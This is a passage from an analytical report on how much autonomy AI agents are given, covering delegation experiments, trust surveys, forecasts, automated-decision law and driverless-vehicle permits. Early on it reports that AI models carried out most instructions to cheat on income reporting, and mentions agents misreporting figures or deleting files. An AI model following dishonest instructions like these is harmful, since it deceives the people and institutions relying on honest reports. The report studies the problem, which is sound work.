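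The results were milder when participants gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do with AI agents. About 25 percent asked for some cheating, much as with written rules, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. When the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants told machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average and human agents 85.0 percent. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports greater cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

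The larger difference was between human and AI agents. Köbis and colleagues report that, across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of instructions for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying, while AI models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not hold for current agents. An organisation that replaces clerks with AI agents may still lose a safeguard its managers had not recognised, because some clerks would have refused to cheat.

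Vague goals also make it harder to distinguish an alignment failure from an intended result. If an agent given the goal of raising profit starts misreporting figures, the log contains only the goal. The manager who set it can say nobody wanted the lie, and an investigator may have no way to tell whether that is true.

The most effective remedy in these experiments was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty and fairness worked less well. Köbis and colleagues call the explicit ban the least scalable remedy they tried, because someone has to write it for each task. The person best placed to add it often profits from leaving it out.

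## Surveys of trust and expert forecasts

The experiments in the previous section each involved at most a few thousand people, usually in one country. Pollsters survey tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries, so their results are the easiest way to compare how willing people in different countries are to rely on AI. But pollsters usually ask about AI in general, and rarely about letting it act without approval.

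### Which countries trust AI most

Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), produced by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is one of the largest international comparisons of trust in AI. It covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Researchers asked employees whether they relied on AI output to inform decisions and whether they were comfortable giving AI tools the information they need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results by country. Worldwide, 53 percent of employees trusted AI at work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80 percent said they used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly and between 40 and 48 percent trusted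 it.

In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries about their broader attitudes toward AI. Fifty-nine percent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said such products made them nervous. The share who said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly was 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, compared with 32 percent in Japan and 31 percent in the United States.

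Opinions about AI seem to change slowly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found little movement since 2023. Almost as many people were excited as nervous, and many were both.

The surveys are better evidence about who will accept AI as an adviser than about who will let it act alone, because none of their questions is about permission. Someone who relies on an AI summary to help decide on a loan may still want a person to make the decision.

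### Whether trust falls with income

According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 57 percent of people surveyed in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Regular use was also higher in emerging economies, at 80 percent compared with 58 percent.

However, the study used the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as emerging economies, although the Emirates have a higher income per person than Italy. Singapore is richer still, and its people trust their government on AI more than people in any other country Ipsos surveyed.

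Kiss (2025) found that people in more democratic countries trusted and accepted AI less, even after accounting for AI literacy and differences in national populations. Kiss estimates that democracy explains some, but not all, of the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. People in undemocratic countries might really be more trusting, or they might hesitate to criticise something their government promotes.

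The samples are another problem, because an online survey in a poor country misses people who are rarely online. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that only 14 percent of adults in India had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half in Japan, Germany and France, as Futurism reported. That is hard to reconcile with more than 80 percent of Indian employees using AI regularly at work.

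Suppose a fifth of a country's workers have the kind of job and internet access that brings them into an online survey, and 80 percent of that fifth use AI. If hardly anyone else does, only about 16 percent of all workers use it. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but such adjustments can't make up for the absence of people who were never online to answer.

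### Where trust and behaviour agree

Stated trust and recorded use are both high in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China, and both low in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* links the country's attitudes to economic gloom and to distrust of companies and the government, though low use may itself make people wary.

Surveys find great enthusiasm for AI in India and Nigeria, but people there use Claude much less than you would expect from their share of the world's population. The pattern is reversed in the United States. Americans trust their government on AI less than people in any other country Ipsos surveyed trust theirs, yet American companies run some of the world's largest driverless taxi services and have given coding agents more autonomy than almost anyone else.

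The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts that most cities with large driverless taxi fleets in 2035 will be in China and the United States. The two countries rank near opposite ends in surveys of trust, so public trust can't be the main factor in where such services start.

One reason is that the public usually isn't asked. A bank's managers can let an agent freeze accounts without finding out what customers think of AI. Distrust matters more when it leads to a law or a refused licence, but it hasn't always done so. Japan's government, for example, favours light regulation even though the public is wary of AI.

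People who are nervous about AI use it anyway. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the previous year.

### What executives say

Executives' opinions should be a better guide to deployments that companies can authorise themselves, because executives make those decisions. In July 2025 the consulting company Capgemini published a survey of 1,500 executives at large companies in 14 countries. The share who trusted fully autonomous AI agents had fallen from 43 to 27 percent in a year. Only 2 percent of the companies had deployed agents at scale.

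Most of the executives who expressed trust in 2024 had probably never used an agent, so trust may have fallen because executives learned what agents get wrong. But Capgemini also found more trust among companies that had begun to implement agents than among those still exploring them. Experience may have reassured the companies implementing agents, or companies that distrusted agents may never have begun to implement them.

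The research company Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025. Three-quarters were at least piloting some kind of AI agent, but only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight. In January 2026 the consulting firm Deloitte reported that about three-quarters of the companies it surveyed expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Both firms sell advice on AI, so they benefit from evidence that companies are unprepared.

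These surveys predate Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to stop asking most Claude Code users for approval by default. The change reached companies whose executives might well have told Capgemini that they didn't trust fully autonomous agents. Such answers could still be sincere, because Capgemini asked about a whole category of technology, while companies grant permission for one kind of decision at a time. An executive who distrusts fully autonomous agents may still be happy to let one run tests.

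### What sets the pace

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will improve and how much that matters. The AI companies expect the fastest change, at least in their own work. These companies expect to finish handing AI research over to agents between 2027 and 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who define this as agents developing their successors without any human direction, review or authorisation. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects companies to have largely handed over AI research in 2027 or 2028.

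The argument for these dates is that waiting for people holds a company back more as agents get faster, so a company that keeps human steps falls behind one that drops them. But the companies' dates are partly targets, which can be a way to impress investors. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could meet that goal while people still decided which models to release.

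In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. The 13-year wait for the implantable defibrillator and the 22-year wait for automatic landing fit this view.

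They also doubt that AI research is as close to full automation as the companies suggest. Most tests of AI researchers use tasks where success is easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Better models may do better, and the researchers plan to repeat the test.

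Whether a program can check an agent's work affects what the agent is allowed to do, as well as what it is able to do. If a program can check the work, a company can do without the human reviewer. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research direction is wise, so a laboratory might hand over nearly all its coding by 2028 and still have people choose its goals.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation much later than the companies do. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040. But he also saw about a 20 percent chance of something like the companies' timetable, with a rapid burst of progress before 2029 ending in AI better than any human expert.

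*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the spring 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050.

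The forecast date is a poor guide to when an AI agent will first be allowed to make a consequential decision. The defibrillator had to make only one decision well, and it was allowed to do so in 1985. Similarly, an agent that handles insurance claims well doesn't also have to outperform lawyers and architects.

### Forecasts for particular sectors

Few forecasters have given both a probability and a date for AI acting without approval in a named sector. The institute's panel came close with its forecast for driverless taxis. No one approves each turn these taxis make, so a forecast of their trips is also a forecast of how much autonomy they will be given. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide about 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the public's median was 8 points lower. The forecast gives a date and a share of trips, but not how likely the panel thought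 any particular outcome was.

The World Economic Forum forecast in April 2025 that large numbers of driverless taxis would operate in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, and that Europe would remain cautious until at least 2030. Gartner predicted in March 2025 that AI agents would resolve 80 percent of common customer-service problems without human involvement by 2029. Most of those problems would be ones like refunds and forgotten passwords, where a mistake does little harm.

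The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following year and grades them afterwards. Its predictions for 2027 include a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. It also predicts that an American regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal share price movement on correlated orders from small investors' agents. That would be an example of the problem described in the first section, where many copies of one model make the same mistake at once. The report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so readers can't tell how confident the forecasters were.

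### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have recently underestimated what AI can do. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80 percent success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

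Mathematics moved even faster. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert in 2025 gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4 percentage points a year. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. This fits the pattern of AI advancing faster than experts forecast, though one early success doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

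Forecasts of when people would let machines act have more often been too early than too late. The World Economic Forum notes that early forecasters expected mass adoption of self-driving cars in the 2020s. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, and there were none. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and rely on radiologists.

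A forecaster can be good at predicting technology and poor at predicting politics and culture. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would become agents, but that most of its political and cultural ones did not. Good results in other fields are only partly reassuring. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts. They generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

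How much to discount a forecast therefore depends on who has to give permission. Anthropic could change Claude Code's default without asking anyone outside the company. For decisions like that, a forecast of what AI will be able to do is a fairly good guide to what it will be allowed to do. Forecasting AI use in hospitals also requires predicting what regulators, insurers and doctors will accept. The companies are probably more accurate about their own laboratories, and Kapoor and colleagues about hospitals.

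## Laws on decisions made by machines

Carmakers and makers of medical devices generally need a regulator's permission before their machines can act alone. A lender, an employer or an insurer that hands decisions to an AI agent usually needs no permission, but it must still obey general laws on data protection, discrimination, contracts and negligence. Few of these laws require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. More often they give the person affected a right to object afterwards, and countries differ mainly in how strong that right is.

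Laws written specifically for automated decisions mostly protect individuals. They apply to an agent that refuses someone a loan, but hardly at all to one that rewrites a company's software, so they have little effect on programming, the field where agents have the most autonomy.

### The European rule against machine-only decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

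An organisation can still let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. The regulation mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law might authorise. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

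In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that Article 22 is a prohibition, although it reads like a right that somebody has to claim. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody complains. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the information, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

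The court disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. If producing the score didn't count as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, and the lender couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated the score.

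When a bank has an agent recommend a decision and a clerk approve it, the clerk's click counts as prior approval in the sense used in the first section, but it may not count as a human decision in Europe. The judgment concerned a score that passed between two companies, so courts might not extend it to a recommendation inside one bank. However, European data protection authorities have long said that Article 22 still applies to a decision that gets only a token review, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

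A clerk who clicks yes four hundred times a day gives a bank little legal protection. The bank might do better to rely openly on the contract exception, drop the clerk and offer a proper review to anyone who asks for one. The law could therefore encourage banks to remove people from these decisions, even though it was meant to keep them involved.

The scope of the contract exception is unclear. The authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, and a lender with plenty of staff might struggle to show that only a machine could do the work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions under this exception even where a person could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first joint draft left the change out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the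 first draft* (2026).

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 was unchanged at the end of 2026.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its "high-risk" category includes many systems used in hiring, public benefits and lending. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are in this category, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

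Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve a decision in advance. The main exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical traits, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight has to suit the risk and the degree of autonomy. For some of these systems, a company could probably comply by having a trained person watch the agent and be able to stop it. That arrangement is close to the highest level of autonomy on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

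Human oversight may not be enough when an agent works quickly. If an agent decides 2,000 loan applications an hour and wrongly refuses 1 percent of them, an overseer who checks 20 an hour will come across a wrong refusal about once every five hours. By then the agent will have wrongly refused about 100 people, or more if the overseer doesn't recognise the mistake.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*). They must follow the maker's instructions, appoint competent overseers, check the quality of their input data, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute, whereas most of the others require only reasonable care.

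None of these high-risk rules applied at the end of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will apply to systems in areas such as lending and hiring from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

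A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, but without them it can't be sure that it does. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

The same regulation also slightly narrowed the category of AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. The category now excludes systems intended only for convenience, efficiency or automation. Because the company that provides a system determines its intended purpose, it may avoid the strictest rules by describing its agent as a convenience, even if customers come to depend on the agent for safety.

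### Government decisions in Germany and France

Germany limits automated decisions more strictly for public authorities than for private lenders. Section 35a, added to the federal Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement. Tax and benefits offices follow separate provisions.

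A vehicle tax bill meets this test, because the law fixes the amount once the office knows the vehicle's details. A decision fails the test if the statute provides that an official "may" grant something, because the official has to weigh the circumstances. AI agents have an advantage over older software mainly in cases that need judgement, which are the cases the rule reserves for people. In those cases, an agent can still prepare the file and draft the decision, but an official has to make it.

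In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A language model doesn't normally change itself between cases, but if its supplier replaces it with a new version, the authority may be applying different rules that nobody there has approved.

Public servants in both countries can still defer to a machine's recommendation, and the experiments described earlier suggest that they sometimes will. The rules determine who is formally responsible, but they don't ensure that an official reads each file. They do make it harder for a government to issue automated welfare debts on a doubtful legal basis, as Australia did under Robodebt.

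### Lighter rules in Britain and Asia

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a general permission, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now let machines make significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. They have to tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, for example about health, religion or ethnic origin.

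British law treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers. Britain's data protection regulator had not adapted its AI guidance to generative systems by July 2026, according to Reed and colleagues, so companies had a permissive law but little advice on applying it to agents.

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, make named people accountable and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking whether that approval remains effective, because reviewers can become complacent. The framework is voluntary, and Singapore's data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR.

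Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, is meant mainly to promote the technology. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate and give advice, but the law contains no fines. Japan's data protection law doesn't give people a general right to refuse a machine's decision.

South Korea's rules are closer to Europe's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and have people supervise it. High-impact uses include loan screening. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Since 2024, a provision in the country's data protection law has let people refuse some fully automated decisions and ask for an explanation of others.

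China also has a general rule, Article 24 of its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law. Under it, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse a decision that a machine made alone. On paper, this is at least as protective as the British rule. To widen the use of agents, the State Council set targets in August 2025 of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could expose their users to cyberattacks.

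### The United States

No general American law limits machine-only decisions. Federal law regulates particular areas instead, and some states have added rules of their own.

The strictest state rules concern health insurance. Since January 2025, insurers in California can't let AI refuse or delay treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision. Texas passed a similar restriction in 2025. Software can still approve treatment, so these laws protect patients from wrongful refusals without slowing approvals. Loan Prospector, a mortgage program from the 1990s, worked in a similar way. It could accept a borrower but had to pass doubtful cases to a person.

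California's privacy regulator has also written rules for software that replaces human judgement in important decisions about people, including those about jobs and housing. From January 2027, companies must tell people before using it and generally let them opt out. They don't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Much of the data banks hold falls outside California's privacy law because federal financial law already covers it.

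Colorado's new law, described in the first section, covers lending and defines human review strictly, but a court could delay it beyond January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Congress has not settled how to regulate decisions made by machines. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, reintroduced in 2025, would make large companies assess the effects of the systems they use for critical decisions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same year, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

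### One refused loan in four places

Suppose a person applies online for a $10,000 loan. The lender's AI agent reads the applicant's bank statements, gets a credit score, compares the results with the lender's policy and sends a refusal. Nobody at the lender looks at the case.

| Where | Could the agent refuse alone at the end of 2026? | What can the applicant demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if an exception in Article 22 applies | An explanation, a review by a person and a chance to contest the refusal |
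| United Kingdom | Yes, unless the decision uses sensitive data | Information about the decision, a review by a person and a chance to contest it |
| Colorado | Yes | The main reasons, under federal law; human review once the state law takes effect |
| Singapore | Yes | No specific right to a person's review |

In all four places, a lender could let the agent act without prior approval. Germany has the most conditions. A lender there would probably argue that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, but a court might not accept this. An EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically.

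Reading bank statements creates another problem in Germany and Britain, because payments to a clinic, a trade union or a church can reveal sensitive information. A traditional credit score uses a fixed set of inputs, so a lender can leave such information out. An agent that reads everything may be influenced by these payments even if no one told it to consider them, and the lender may be unable to show that the agent ignored them.

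In the United States, lenders have to give the specific reasons for refusing credit, normally within 30 days of a completed application. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) shows why this may be difficult. In an experiment with credit data, a routine update to the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the new model could not reproduce or explain the old refusal.

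Han defines a "verifiability gap" as the evidence a decision requires minus the evidence the organisation kept, or zero if it kept enough. The requirement rises as the agent moves from assisting to recommending, acting with approval and acting alone. Using a fixed version of a supplier's model doesn't close the gap, because other parts of the supplier's system can still change. A lender would need to save the data, the results from each tool and the policy as they stood when the decision was made.

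Reproducing a result isn't sufficient either. Han found that a system could give perfectly consistent answers because it had stopped distinguishing between applicants, so a regulator who tested only for consistency would give it a perfect score.

The right to a review on request costs lenders much less than prior approval. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, and reviewing one takes 20 minutes at €30 an hour. Reviewing all of them would cost €1 million. If only 2 percent of those applicants asked for a review, it would cost €20,000. The right is therefore unlikely to stop lenders from giving agents autonomy. It also doesn't correct wrong refusals that applicants don't contest, and people who expect to lose or don't understand the refusal letter may never contest one.

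### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Regulators have generally rejected an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of people from minority groups as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no official had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its results.

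Reed and colleagues think the standard is less strict in practice than it looks. Regulators often don't punish an organisation that followed their guidance, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for a single failure if the organisation had sensible controls. The standard is therefore closer to a duty of diligence than to a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

A victim who wants compensation may have to prove negligence, which usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Some legal scholars argue that many AI errors are unforeseeable, so nobody would be negligent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A company might not predict the exact command an agent will use to delete a customer's files, but after enough published incidents it can hardly argue that it didn't know agents sometimes delete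 files.

The reply seems stronger to me, at least for common failures. It also means liability will grow as incidents accumulate, since each one makes it harder for companies to present the next as a surprise. Companies would then bear more of the harm their agents cause, which would make review more worthwhile to them in the break-even calculation from the first section.

The EU's new product liability rules will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so an applicant whom an AI agent refused couldn't use them. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

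The company that used the agent is usually the easiest to sue, even if another party was at fault. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but not the weaknesses. An error can also result from a combination of choices that were each reasonable. One response is to divide liability by relative fault, as Colorado does, though a court first has to work out who did what.

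American courts have begun to consider the liability of suppliers too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a claim could proceed on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Developers could respond by restricting what their customers' agents may do alone, and Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions.

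### Whether an agent's promise is binding

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages because the airline had negligently misled them, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot's promise creates a contract.

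Under American federal and state statutes from around 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an automated program made it. The statutes don't settle what happens when a program makes a contract its owner never wanted.

Reed and colleagues describe a model law from the United Nations' trade law commission that makes the user of an automated system responsible for what it agrees to, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If an agent orders 500 office chairs instead of 50 at the normal price, the buyer probably has to pay for them. If an agent sells a new car for a dollar, the customer should have realised that something was wrong. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

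In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This made sense because the program always responded to the same input in the same way. This approach would work badly for an AI agent, whose programmer may be unable to predict what it will agree to.

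### Insurance

Insurance could turn an uncertain liability into a known annual cost, but insurers are still deciding what they will cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company whose insurer adopts them could lose cover it assumed it had. Other insurers have added cover, including some at Lloyd's of London that in 2025 began to insure against losses caused by the errors of AI chatbots and similar tools.

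Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, could discourage the use of agents if companies couldn't insure against it. Their paper promotes a system for registering agents and tracing responsibility, so they have an interest in emphasising the gap. Their basic point still holds for rare, very large losses, which a small company couldn't pay from its own funds.

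Insurers can cover thousands of customers against independent accidents because only a few customers have one in any given year. If thousands of customers run the same AI model and it develops a fault, they may all claim at once. An insurer may therefore limit the total it will pay, or require human approval for the largest decisions even where the law doesn't.

### Do strict rules delay autonomy?

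One argument is that oversight rules delay autonomy by adding cost and legal risk. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and argues that postponing them only bought time. The long waits for the implantable defibrillator and automatic landing give some support to the argument that oversight rules cause delay.

Others reply that clear rules lead companies to adopt autonomous systems sooner, because companies then know what they risk. The lender in the loan example would save about €980,000 a year by reviewing refusals only on request. If the law is unclear and its lawyers see a 5 percent chance each year of having to pay €40 million in compensation, the expected cost is €2 million a year, so the lender keeps its reviewers. If a new rule confirms that review on request is enough, it can dismiss them.

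But if the new rule required a person to check every refusal, the lender would have certainty and the agent would have no autonomy over refusals. The two arguments are therefore about different things, since a clear rule can be either permissive or strict. Autonomy comes sooner under a clear rule that allows it on conditions a company can afford. Britain's law comes fairly close to this, though it lacks guidance on agents. The EU's postponement spared companies the strict rules for a time but prolonged the uncertainty about what those rules will require.

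Differences between countries suggest that neither argument explains much. Denmark and Romania are both subject to the GDPR and the AI Act, but in 2025 firms in Denmark were about eight times as likely to use AI. Japan has one of the lightest laws but was slow to adopt generative AI. These figures measure the use of AI, not how much it is allowed to decide, so the law could still matter more when a company that already has an agent considers letting it act without approval.

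Rules can also discourage companies from watching their agents closely. Reed and colleagues note that careful monitoring produces evidence of failures, which regulators can use against the company. If a British bank's monitoring reveals discrimination, the bank could face trouble under both financial regulation and data protection law. A company that monitors very little can more easily plead ignorance. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating companies that find and report their own failures more leniently, as Britain's data protection regulator already promises to do.

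### Enforcement

Comparing legal texts doesn't show how often anyone enforces them. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the EU's highest court ruled in December 2023, after which the case still had to go back to the German court. Lenders made many automated decisions in those five years, and only someone with patience and legal help could have pursued the case that far.

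The texts also do not show how many refused applicants ask for a person's review, or how often the reviewer changes the result. The right to a review provides much less protection if one applicant in a thousand uses it than if one in five does. Companies have these figures, but none of the laws described here generally requires their publication.

A strict law with no active regulator may restrain companies less than a lenient law with a strong one. South Korea has postponed its fines, and some EU countries were late in creating the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. Singapore's laws are among the most permissive as written, but its financial regulator has a great deal of informal influence over the banks it licenses, so a bank there might treat voluntary guidance as binding.

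Robodebt shows the risk of relying on legal texts, because the Australian government continued the scheme for more than two years after a tribunal found that one of the debts had no legal basis.

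## Deployments a regulator approved: driverless vehicles and medical AI

A company usually needs a government's permission or an exemption before it can let an AI agent drive a taxi or prescribe medicine alone. Officials tend to grant it in steps, requiring less supervision at each one.

### Where vehicles run with nobody on board

A driverless taxi meets the test for granted autonomy because nobody approves each turn it makes, and a bad turn can kill someone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 areas of the United States where the cars operated, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid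 "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 cities.

American states decide whether a car may drive itself, and their requirements differ widely. The federal government regulates the vehicle and can force a recall, but it doesn't license software as a driver.

| Place | Who gives permission | What has run with nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| California | The motor vehicle department for the car, the utilities commission for paid rides | Waymo taxis, on city streets only since November 2026 |
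| Arizona | The company certifies to the state that it meets the rules | Waymo taxis, with 92 million miles in Phoenix by June 2026 |
| Texas | Nobody until 2025, then a state authorisation | Waymo taxis and some freight trucks |
| Chinese cities | City governments, one stage at a time | Taxis from Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide |
| Abu Dhabi | Local and federal authorities | WeRide taxis, since November 2025 |
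| Japan | The transport ministry and the prefecture's public safety commission | Slow shuttles on fixed routes, since 2023 |
| Germany | The federal motor authority for the car, the state for the area it serves | Little beyond trials, most with a safety driver |

Baidu's Apollo Go service is Waymo's nearest rival in size. It passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in late October 2025, and Wuhan was its biggest market. Chinese officials grant permission in stages. In Beijing, companies first had to keep a safety worker in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, then in the back, before they could send out cars with no worker on board.

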